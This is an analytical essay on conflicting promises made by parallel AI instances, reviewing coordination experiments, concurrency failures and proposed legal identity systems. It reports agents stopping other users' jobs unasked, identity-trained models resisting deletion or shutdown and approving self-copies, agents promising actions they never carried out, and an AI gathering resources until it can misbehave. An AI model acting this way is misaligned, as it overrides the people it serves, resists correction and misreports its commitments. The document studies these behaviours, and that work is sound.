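A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel a promise fixed most of the larger models' errors but not the smaller models'. Information about whether the promise was still owed helped the smaller models. Information only about whom it was owed to made three of the four models tested more likely to carry out a promise after being released from it. When the models kept their own ledger of commitments, four of five stopped doing this. With both the ledger and the policy, GPT-6 Luna handled 83% of episodes correctly, compared with 49% under the policy alone. A shop's shared ledger should therefore probably record whether each promise is still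 open as well as the customer's name.

In the tests by Wei and colleagues, the models made these mistakes even though each assistant had only one promise to keep and the whole history, including that promise, in its context. An instance talking to Ben is at a greater disadvantage because it has never seen the promise to Ana.

### Separate agents and one shared resource

Case 2 has a much closer experimental counterpart. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a team in which each user has their own agent with a single coordinator that serves everybody. It tested up to five models in 77 scenarios. In one set of scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers ask agents to run jobs overnight on a shared token budget that is too small for all of them. For example, one group of four researchers wanted jobs that needed 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million.

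The researchers scored each run by the value of the finished jobs, as a percentage of the best possible result:

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator for all users | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, with messaging | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, without messaging | 7% | 2% |

Messaging helped a lot but recovered less than half of the coordinator's result. In larger teams, many agents never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Without asking, the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Adding a lead agent to direct the others improved the Claude teams at every size.

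In another set of scenarios, groups of users share a food order or a booking, and one user makes a specific request, such as having only a side dish. In 94–99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, somebody had sent this request to the agent that placed it. But that agent had the request in its context when it committed in only 47–67% of these runs, because agents often acted before reading their messages. In Lamport's terms, a message links two events only once the recipient has received it. Agents honoured the request in 56–68% of runs when they had it in context, and in 19–36% when they didn't.

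The researchers then reran failed episodes with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, and Sonnet 5 teams in 62%. Rerunning the failed episodes without the rule gave 46% and 30%, so the rule accounts for only part of the recovery. Letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference, because the lead could also check out before reading its messages.

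The clinic scenarios come closest to involving an existing commitment. An urgent patient contacts a clinic whose calendar is full, so an agent can help only by displacing a patient who already has an appointment. A run succeeds only if the urgent patient gets a slot in time and the displaced patient gets a new appointment. The rebooking requirement resembles a remedial duty. When the facts about a patient's urgency arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded with 70% of patients and the coordinator with 85%.

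Missing information explained only some of these failures. In 57% of the cases where an Opus 5 team missed the deadline, the agent handling the patient already had every relevant fact. Opus 5 agents usually booked a later day when they should have displaced a routine appointment. The researchers then told every agent not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. With these instructions, the teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. Many of the missed patients' cases would meet Pettit's feedback requirement, yet the agents still needed to be told which claim should take priority.

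Paliskara and colleagues gave each agent a different user to serve. Instances working for a shop talk to different customers but share an employer, so they may have less reason to compete. No one in these scenarios has promised the same budget to two people, so the results are relevant to how a conflict arises but not to what instances do once two people have a claim.

### Noticing a conflict and acting on it

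Suppose ten instances can all see in the ledger that the shop has promised one unit twice. Any of them could write to Ben, but each might leave it to the others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for it in teams of agents running on the same model.

They asked either one agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a project manager, who divided the work, and eight coders. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both. In the test set of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 at $500 each would bring the average to

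$$\frac{27 \times 4000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = 1445$$

dollars. Like a shop with two customers and one unit, the agents had to decide which demand to fail.

The teams missed more sepsis cases than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a task that involved recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17.

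Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. On average, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on the sepsis task, but the difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers allowed for these three behaviours. This is fairly strong evidence that diffused responsibility explains most of the gap on that task. The three behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task.

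Group chats and having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy combined written safety goals with a lead who was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. A shop could similarly make one instance or employee responsible for finding double promises and contacting the customers, since a shared ledger does not do this by itself.

The comparison is limited because Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and a manager assigned their coders narrow tasks. An instance that handles a whole sale has a broader task, though "help this customer" may still leave other customers outside its scope.

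### Copies that act at the same moment

Identical agents can get in each other's way because they reason alike. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses a classic computing puzzle in which philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair, and each needs both neighbouring forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat and everybody waits. This is a deadlock, which locks can also cause.

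When five copies of a model acted simultaneously in the dining philosophers problem, deadlock rates ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that chose at random deadlocked in 13% of runs. The Gemini agents never deadlocked when they took turns, or when the instructions told some to reach for the left fork first and others for the right. They still deadlocked in 87% of runs when they exchanged one round of messages before acting, but in none of 20 runs when they exchanged three. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better without help.

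During the three-round exchanges, the Gemini agents did what they had said they would do 76% of the time. Their statements were promises only in the weak sense that they predicted the agents' own actions, and the agents made them to other copies, not to customers who might rely on them. But an instance that treated another's stated plan as settled would have been wrong about a quarter of the time.

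Giving copies of a model different inputs can make them behave differently enough to divide work. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could each send a request to resource A or resource B, or wait. A group finished all eight of its jobs only if at least six requests went to A and at least two to B. In one test, giving the agents different numbers barely changed the total sent to A, from 160 of 216 requests to 158. But the requests were better mixed within groups, and nine of the 24 groups finished every job. The shop could likewise give each instance a different part of the stock to sell.

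In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had groups of three small models discuss questions such as how many plastic disks a jar contained. The agreed answer was more accurate than the average of the three separate answers when the models came from different companies, but discussion brought no measurable improvement when all three were copies of one model. The result was the same when the groups judged research papers.

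So a shop that asks three instances whether Ana or Ben has the better claim should not expect their discussion to add much to three separate answers. Three copies of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, beat the mixed groups at counting disks, so a mixed group is not always the better choice. The experiment measured accuracy, and three instances that agree on the right customer might still be no better at keeping the promise.

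Models may also act differently when told that they are dealing with something similar to themselves. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told each model how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 70% of its answers, and never at 100%.

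The models mostly said they cooperated because it would benefit them, since a similar player would probably make the same choice. This reasoning could give two instances a common policy, but Ben's instance would still need feedback to learn of the promise to Ana. Similarity scores may also mislead models, since Gemini and Claude responded to them even when they were random noise.

### What a model takes "I" to mean

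An instance might be more likely to keep another instance's promise if it thinks of that instance as itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested whether a model's idea of itself affects its choices, though not with promises. They trained versions of five open-weight models, each to identify with its weights, the running instance, the model family, its goal or its preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short question-and-answer dialogues that described what "I" referred to and when it would end. They removed any statement about what the model wanted or should do.

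The training changed choices that had never come up in the dialogues. Models trained to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to replace and delete those weights. Models trained to identify with the running instance became 52 points more likely to reject ending it. Mostly, the models became more protective only of the thing they identified with, and often less protective of the rest.

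The researchers also told each model about an identical deployment running elsewhere and asked whether the model considered that deployment to be itself. Models without identity training said yes in fewer than 1% of answers. Those trained to identify with their weights said yes in 70%, and those trained to identify with the instance never did. The models trained to identify with their weights were also much more willing to hand their work to an identical deployment (74%) than to an unrelated one (18%).

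Nobody has shown that a model which calls its copy "me" would also treat the copy's promises as its own. The models chose between labelled options in short written scenarios, with no customer and nothing to deliver. A model could also accept that another instance was itself and still disown the promise, as people sometimes do with promises they made years ago. Encouraging this self-image also has a drawback, because the weights-trained models approved making another copy of themselves in 53% of answers, up from 15% before training.

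Even if instances honoured each other's promises, their reasons for doing so would matter. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) discusses recent incidents in which OpenAI models helped similar agents, sometimes apparently at the expense of their own success. The agents might have cared about the group, or they might have helped only because the others shared their goals. An agent that cares about the group can be expected to keep helping when its own reward conflicts with a copy's, while one that helps only because of shared goals can be expected to stop.

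Perrault and Wilder ran experiments in a simulated world where instances earn credits to pay for their computing. In one scenario, an instance has 9 credits and must pay 10 at the end of the round or be shut down. The other model has 20 credits, and the instance chooses which set of tasks the two will do. Different models appeared to cooperate for different reasons. Perrault and Wilder warn that changes in wording can greatly alter what current models do, so the results may not carry over to a shop.

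Their approach suggests a better test of promises. Researchers could show Ben's instance the entry reserving the unit for Ana, then vary whether Ana's promise came from an identical instance, a different model or a human clerk. They could also reward the instance for selling to Ben. If it kept the promise only when it wasn't rewarded for breaking it, the promise would give Ana little protection when other customers wanted the unit.

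### Overwritten and outdated records

A ledger can fail even when every instance tries to follow it. *S-Bus* (2026) defines a race in which two agents read the same version of a record and each saves a change without rereading it. One change can then silently overwrite the other. Suppose both instances open the shop's ledger while it lists no promises. Ana's instance adds her name and saves. Ben's instance then saves a copy that lists only Ben. The ledger now shows one unit and one promise, so anyone checking it would see no problem, but the shop has lost its record of what it owes Ana.

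*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reproduces a silently lost update in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance. In the paper's hypothetical example, a flight-booking agent reads a travel date of 14 June and spends several seconds preparing the reservation. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent, and the first agent books the old date. Instances that write long replies leave more time for such a change than ordinary programs do.

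Rejecting every action based on an old version of the record is an obvious safeguard, but it can block harmless actions. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) propose checking the facts an action depends on when an instance writes to the record. Ben's purchase can go ahead if an employee corrects a spelling mistake in the product description while he is paying, but not if another instance reserves the unit. Lyu and colleagues note that an AI agent can often make this distinction itself, for example by ignoring a new log entry that is irrelevant to its plan.

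None of this helps if the instance never writes to the ledger. Tang and colleagues found that every model they tested sometimes made a promise without calling the available tool needed to keep it, such as promising a reminder without scheduling one. Telling the small models the facts of their situation helped when no tool could do the job, but made no difference when a scheduler was available. An instance might likewise tell Ana "it's yours" and never reserve the unit. Ben's instance could then check the stock record properly, find the unit free and promise it again. These experiments involved one conversation at a time, but they show how two instances could promise the same unit without any failure in the record itself.

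### Chatbots and shopkeepers in use

The best-known decided case about a chatbot's assurances, the 2024 Air Canada case, involved only one customer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on the airline's website told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. Another page on the same website ruled out applications after travel, and the airline argued that he should have read it. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was right and another wrong. It awarded him the difference in fares, about C$650, plus interest and fees.

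The airline made two incompatible statements, both to Moffatt. The case supports Ben if the shop argues that he should have distrusted his instance and checked elsewhere. It doesn't help a court choose between Ben and Ana, because the airline could pay Moffatt without taking anything from another passenger.

In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Staff talked it into handing out discount codes and giving some goods away. At one point it also told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, which it could not do. The discounts are more relevant to Ana and Ben, because a shopkeeper that grants whatever the current customer asks for will eventually promise two people the same thing, even if it has a perfect record of its stock.

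In a later trial, Project Deal, Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings on their behalf, and the employees then exchanged the real goods. Anthropic ran several versions of this market with the same people and possessions, so agents could sell one item to different buyers in different versions. Anthropic honoured the deals from only one version, so no owner owed the same item to two buyers. Neither trial was designed to test what happens when two people are promised the same item and both expect to collect it.

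## Proposals for fixing who is bound and what has been promised

Unlike Anthropic in Project Deal, an ordinary shop has to honour the promises made in every conversation it runs. It therefore needs to decide in advance who is bound by an instance's promises, and to stop its instances from promising more than the shop can deliver.

Businesses are already worried about who is bound by an AI agent's actions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that banks have begun to block outside AI agents from customers' accounts, partly because no agreed standard lets a bank check what the customer authorised. It also quotes a filing in which Anthropic tells investors that it is unclear when an AI agent's actions bind the user or business that deployed it.

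### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin" identity for a link between each act of an AI and a human who can answer for it, much as banking rules link an account to a known customer. In their story about a home assistant and its seventeen copies, FBI agents arrive three months later because the household's network has been using a defence contractor's. Some of the AIs involved no longer exist and nobody recognises the build number in the log, but thin identity would at least give the investigators a person to question.

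Earlier researchers proposed identifiers for AI systems for similar reasons. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) compares them to serial numbers on consumer products and proposes giving each instance its own, so that a client could complain about a particular one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an identifier would let people restrict one harmful AI agent without stopping the rest, but warns that attackers could steal identifiers or use them to target an agent's user. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) pairs each identifier with a named human owner. An identifier would let Ben show which instance promised him the unit, but not that the instance had the authority to promise it.

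"Thick" identity separates one AI actor from another. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need thick identity because the humans who deploy AIs cannot review every decision, and some of those humans will be beyond the law's reach or unable to pay. They draw an analogy to an employee who attacks someone. The employer may be liable, but the law also needs a way to deter the employee, who knows about the attack in advance and can prevent it most easily.

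A penalty deters only if it reaches the right actor. Suppose one identical twin always gets the blame for what the other does. If the guilty twin doesn't care about her sister, punishing her sister won't deter her. If both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, the law has to punish both. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law should draw the boundaries between AI actors according to their goals.

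By that test, Ana's and Ben's instances are one actor if both are trying to make the shop succeed, but two if each is trying to get the unit for its own customer, even though their weights are identical. Pettit's theory of groups might count them differently because it depends on whether members keep track of what the group has already said, and two instances could share every goal without ever learning of each other's promises.

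### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose a single legal entity to provide both kinds of identity, the *algorithmic corporation* or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose who they are. They would normally risk only what they had invested, but a court could reach their personal assets if, for example, they had underfunded the A-corp or used it to hide a fraud.

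Every binding act needs a digital certificate:

1. The owner sets up the A-corp and gives a managing AI its private key, a secret code that produces signatures nobody else can forge.
2. The manager issues tokens to other AIs. Each token carries limits, so one instance might inspect network settings while another may also spend up to $100.
3. When an instance acts for the A-corp, it presents its token, and the other party's software checks the signature and the limits against a public registry.
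4. If the check succeeds, the act is the A-corp's own. If it fails, the transaction stops, like a card payment above the cardholder's limit.

This would replace much of the law on apparent authority. In Kleinberger's art auction, for example, a public registry would have shown the broker's secret limit, and the bid would have failed. An A-corp's acts would have no legal effect without a certificate. It couldn't escape a certified contract by arguing that a subordinate AI had exceeded its powers, because the law would not recognise the subordinate as a separate actor.

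Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough people would adopt the system voluntarily, because a money launderer prefers anonymity and a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with the AI. They think the law should eventually require AIs to present credentials for significant public dealings and businesses to check them.

### Scarce resources and coherent goals

Arbel and colleagues also offer a reason why the AIs inside an A-corp would act as one body, starting from their need for resources. An AI needs computing power to run and usually needs money or other property to achieve anything, and the A-corp owns these resources. If a manager gives broad powers to an AI with different goals, that AI may spend the resources on something else.

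In one example, one instance is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul instance holds the key, it might let the Copenhagen instance research cars to the airport, but it has good reason not to let it buy the tickets. The Copenhagen instance may accept this because it can do little without the A-corp's resources. Managers will sometimes trust the wrong AI, but an A-corp whose managers pursue rival goals will tend to run out of money and computing power. Over time, the surviving A-corps should be those whose managers share a coherent set of goals, and nobody outside has to work out each AI's goals.

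The argument is plausible, but it is a prediction about markets that don't exist yet. It also concerns goals, and a shop's instances can share the same goals and still promise the same unit twice. Compensation would give an A-corp a reason to prevent this if the customers who missed out claimed it. But many people won't sue over $80, so an A-corp could overpromise small items for years without losing much money. Arbel and colleagues expect counterparties in high-stakes deals to avoid A-corps that seem unable to pay, but a customer buying a $950 product from a chatbot is less likely to investigate the seller's finances.

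They raise and answer three objections. One is that penalties work on people through fear and pain, which AIs may not have. They reply that a penalty only needs to make an AI's goal harder to achieve, and that they use words like "want" purely to describe behaviour.

Another objection is that an AI might behave well only until it was powerful enough to misbehave, and an A-corp would help it collect resources in the meantime. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can see and confiscate an A-corp's property, that a legal route to resources makes breaking the law less attractive, and that other A-corps would have reason to resist a rogue one. These safeguards work only while courts can enforce their orders against the AI, and Arbel and colleagues accept that A-corps alone cannot solve the whole problem.

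The last objection is that A-corps could come to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues answer that the income from automation will go somewhere in any case, perhaps to a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and keep them out of critical sectors. Their answer depends on voters and legislatures keeping their power over A-corps that may by then be very rich.

### Two valid certificates for one unit

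If the shop in Case 1 is an A-corp and each instance has a token that allows sales of up to $1,000, the promises to Ana and Ben both carry valid certificates.

The A-corp is now bound to both buyers. It cannot argue, as in *Ahern*, that the earlier sale ended the other agent's power, because the registry still listed Ben's instance as authorised. Ben also doesn't have to argue about what he could reasonably believe. But both tokens were within their limits, and neither contained information about the other sale.

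The manager could prevent the clash by giving only one instance permission to sell that unit, or by issuing a single-use permission open to any instance. The second option requires a system to record when the permission has been used, so the shop would again need a shared stock record. In Case 2, three tokens with a limit of 40 hours each would let the consultancy's instances promise 120 hours in total without any of them exceeding its authority.

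### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

In a November 2026 paper, Blycha and colleagues describe a more elaborate system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. It has ten components, but the basic idea is to register each AI system under a responsible legal person and attach its legal limits in a form that software can apply. A program called a *legal interlock* checks each governed act before it happens and can allow it, deny it, escalate it to a human, or forward it to a *control plane*, the system that holds the live legal records.

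They point out that an AI agent can currently create copies with no registration and no record of the authority under which each one acts, and the responsible person may not know that the copies exist. Under their system, each copy would have its own registry entry beneath its creator's, with permissions no wider than the creator's. Cancelling the creator's credential would also cancel its copies' credentials. Someone could still run an unregistered copy of an openly available model on their own hardware, but registered businesses would refuse to deal with it.

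The architecture also has a master mandate that can limit what a whole collection of AI agents does. The consultancy could use it to set a total of 100 hours, which individual tokens cannot do. To enforce the total, however, each interlock would have to check the live record before every promise. Blycha and colleagues let interlocks use a saved copy of their rules and contact the control plane only when a rule requires information they don't have. If three interlocks used the same outdated figure, each could calculate that 40 hours were free.

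Cancelling permissions leaves a similar gap. The shop could openly adopt the rule from *Ahern*, so that a promise to Ana would automatically cancel every other instance's permission to sell the unit. But a business that has not yet received the cancellation can keep accepting a credential until it expires. If credentials last one minute and the cancellation takes three seconds to arrive, a promise made to Ben two seconds after Ana's will still pass the check.

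Blycha and colleagues would require several interlocks to approve selected acts before they happen, somewhat as in two-phase commit. For other acts, their system compares the records afterwards. This comparison could help the shop find a double promise quickly and warn the customers, but it would not prevent one.

Nobody has yet published results on how well the architecture works, but simulations comparing it with existing controls are under way at a supercomputing facility. The closest evidence that Blycha and colleagues cite is a set of tests by Kereopa-Yorke and Praino, who placed a rule-based layer between users and four frontier models that gave advice on behalf of governments. Across about 12,600 scored responses, every model did better with the layer. This is good evidence that software outside a model can enforce rules about sources and refusals. But the tests covered only single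 answers, so they don't show whether such a layer would stop two instances from making conflicting promises.

### Conditions, limits and warnings

A shop can do a lot without any new legal body. If its instances promise the unit "subject to availability", the shop could still sell it to Ben for the extra $50 and then accurately tell Ana that it had gone, because the phrase doesn't specify who decides what is available. A fairer promise would be that Ana gets the unit if the stock system confirms her request within a minute, and that the system handles requests in the order it receives them.

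A condition also moves the risk from the shop to the customer. If a replacement costs $980, an outright promise to sell at $900, backed by full compensation, is worth $80 to Ana whether or not she gets the unit. If the promise is only conditional, and each other conversation has a 2% chance of having already claimed the unit, it is worth about $77 to her with two other conversations and only $29 with 50. She may not mind waiting a minute to find out, but she can't plan if the condition stays open until delivery day.

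The consultancy could make part of each promise conditional. It could promise each of the three clients 33 hours outright and up to seven more if it had them. Its outright promises would then total 99 hours, and it could keep them all. A client who needed the full 40 would know before the work began to look elsewhere.

Another simple measure is to narrow the instances' authority. The shop could let them describe products and quote prices, but allow only the checkout system to commit the shop to a sale. Customers would have to know about this limit, since secret instructions to an agent rarely protect a principal. A line in the chat window saying that no order is final without an order number would probably help Ben more than a cryptographic certificate he never looks at.

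The shop could also have an employee approve some promises, though not all of them if its instances make thousands a month. Blycha and colleagues recognise that copies can produce requests faster than a person can review them. They would limit the rate of requests from all the copies together, and restrict what the copies may do if they exceed it. For a shop, it would make more sense to require approval only for promises of the last few units of a product.

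A shop could also tell customers that other instances are selling the same stock, as Jebb's warning to his broker in *Hill v. Jebb* suggests. Customers would soon stop noticing a permanent notice. But if Ben learned that two other people were asking about the last unit, he could decide not to hire a van yet. Because sellers have a reason to invent rival customers to hurry a buyer, the number of interested customers should come from the stock system, not from the instance trying to make the sale.

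### Paying the people who lose out

None of these measures will prevent every conflict, so a shop or group of shops could set up a fund to pay disappointed customers. Neither Arbel and colleagues nor Blycha and colleagues propose one, though Blycha and colleagues come close in saying that contracts between firms using AI agents should provide for recourse through a guarantee, insurance or escrow, where a third party holds money until agreed conditions are met.

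For the shop that makes 10,000 promises a month, a fund would cost 80 cents per promise without a shared record. A shared record would cost 10 cents per promise and reduce the cost of the fund to 4 cents.

The result changes if many shops pay the same flat fee into a common fund. A shop that built a record would then spend an extra 10 cents per promise and save almost nothing, because the other shops would share the benefit. Each shop's fee should therefore rise with the claims its customers make. This would put the cost on the business best able to prevent the clashes, as the cheapest-avoider argument recommends. Shops would also pay for overpromising even when no customer thought $80 was worth a lawsuit.

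A fund can pay Ben quickly, but the payment releases the shop from its promise only if he accepts it as a settlement.

### What a shared record gives away

Most remedies for double promises rely on a shared record. In Cases 1 and 2, this record can contain almost no private information, since it needs to show only how much stock or time is left.

Case 3 is harder because the resignation itself is secret. Blycha and colleagues' public registry would hold only a *seal*, a code computed from the agreement and some random data. It would leave out names, prices and the text of contracts. The random data keeps the code from revealing anything about the text. Otherwise, an employer could compute the code for "this person plans to resign" for each employee and look for a match. The employee could later use the seal to prove what the agreement said.

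The employer's instance cannot read the sealed entry either, so it gets no warning of a conflict. Any warning would have to disclose something about the promise. Even a sealed entry could be revealing in a small firm. If one appeared an hour after an employee's appointment with the careers assistant, the employer might well guess what it was about.

The vendor could avoid most of this by recording its general policies before anyone confides in an instance. One entry might state that its instances have agreed to tell this employer about any departure they learn of. The employee's instance would read the entry at the start of the conversation and warn the employee. The employer would have to tell its staff about the arrangement, but that would harm the employer much less than exposure of the secret would harm the employee.

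The master mandate in Blycha and colleagues' system can also include barriers that stop information from passing between AI agents. A barrier would keep the resignation out of the employer's conversation. The law might still treat the vendor as knowing about the resignation, so the vendor would also need the employer to agree not to be told what employees say in confidence.

### Promises that nobody authorised

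In Case 4, certificates would help mainly because neither instance would have one. If the developer and the researcher knew to ask for a certificate, they would learn that neither instance could commit anybody to a policy on reporting the model's faults. The developer might then keep running other tests instead of relying on the promise. But the missing certificate would still not oblige anyone to report the faults.

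A valid certificate would not fully solve the problem either. An A-corp answers only for acts that carry its own certificate, and the same weights may be running for thousands of other A-corps. If one A-corp promised that "the model" would report its faults, the promise could cover only the instances working for that A-corp.

Blycha and colleagues' system could do more, because it can escalate a promise outside an instance's mandate to a named person before the instance makes it. That person could authorise one of the promises or refuse both. Blycha and colleagues would also let contracts make the responsible person liable for unregistered copies. This would help the developer if such a copy had made the promise, but nothing in Case 4 suggests that either instance was unregistered.

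With identifiers, the developer and the researcher would at least know which operator to ask, and the operator could make a commitment about its own instances. A commitment covering every deployment would probably require a published policy from the company that maintains the model.

A compensation fund is poorly suited here. The harm from a late fault report would be hard to price, and people might coax instances into making extravagant promises to claim compensation.

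The easiest remedy is for instances to promise only what they can do themselves. An instance could tell the developer, "I'll report any fault I notice in this conversation, but I can't speak for other instances." Another could tell the researcher that it will not raise the faults in their conversation. These promises don't conflict because each covers a different conversation. But the developer and the researcher would both know they were getting much less than they wanted.
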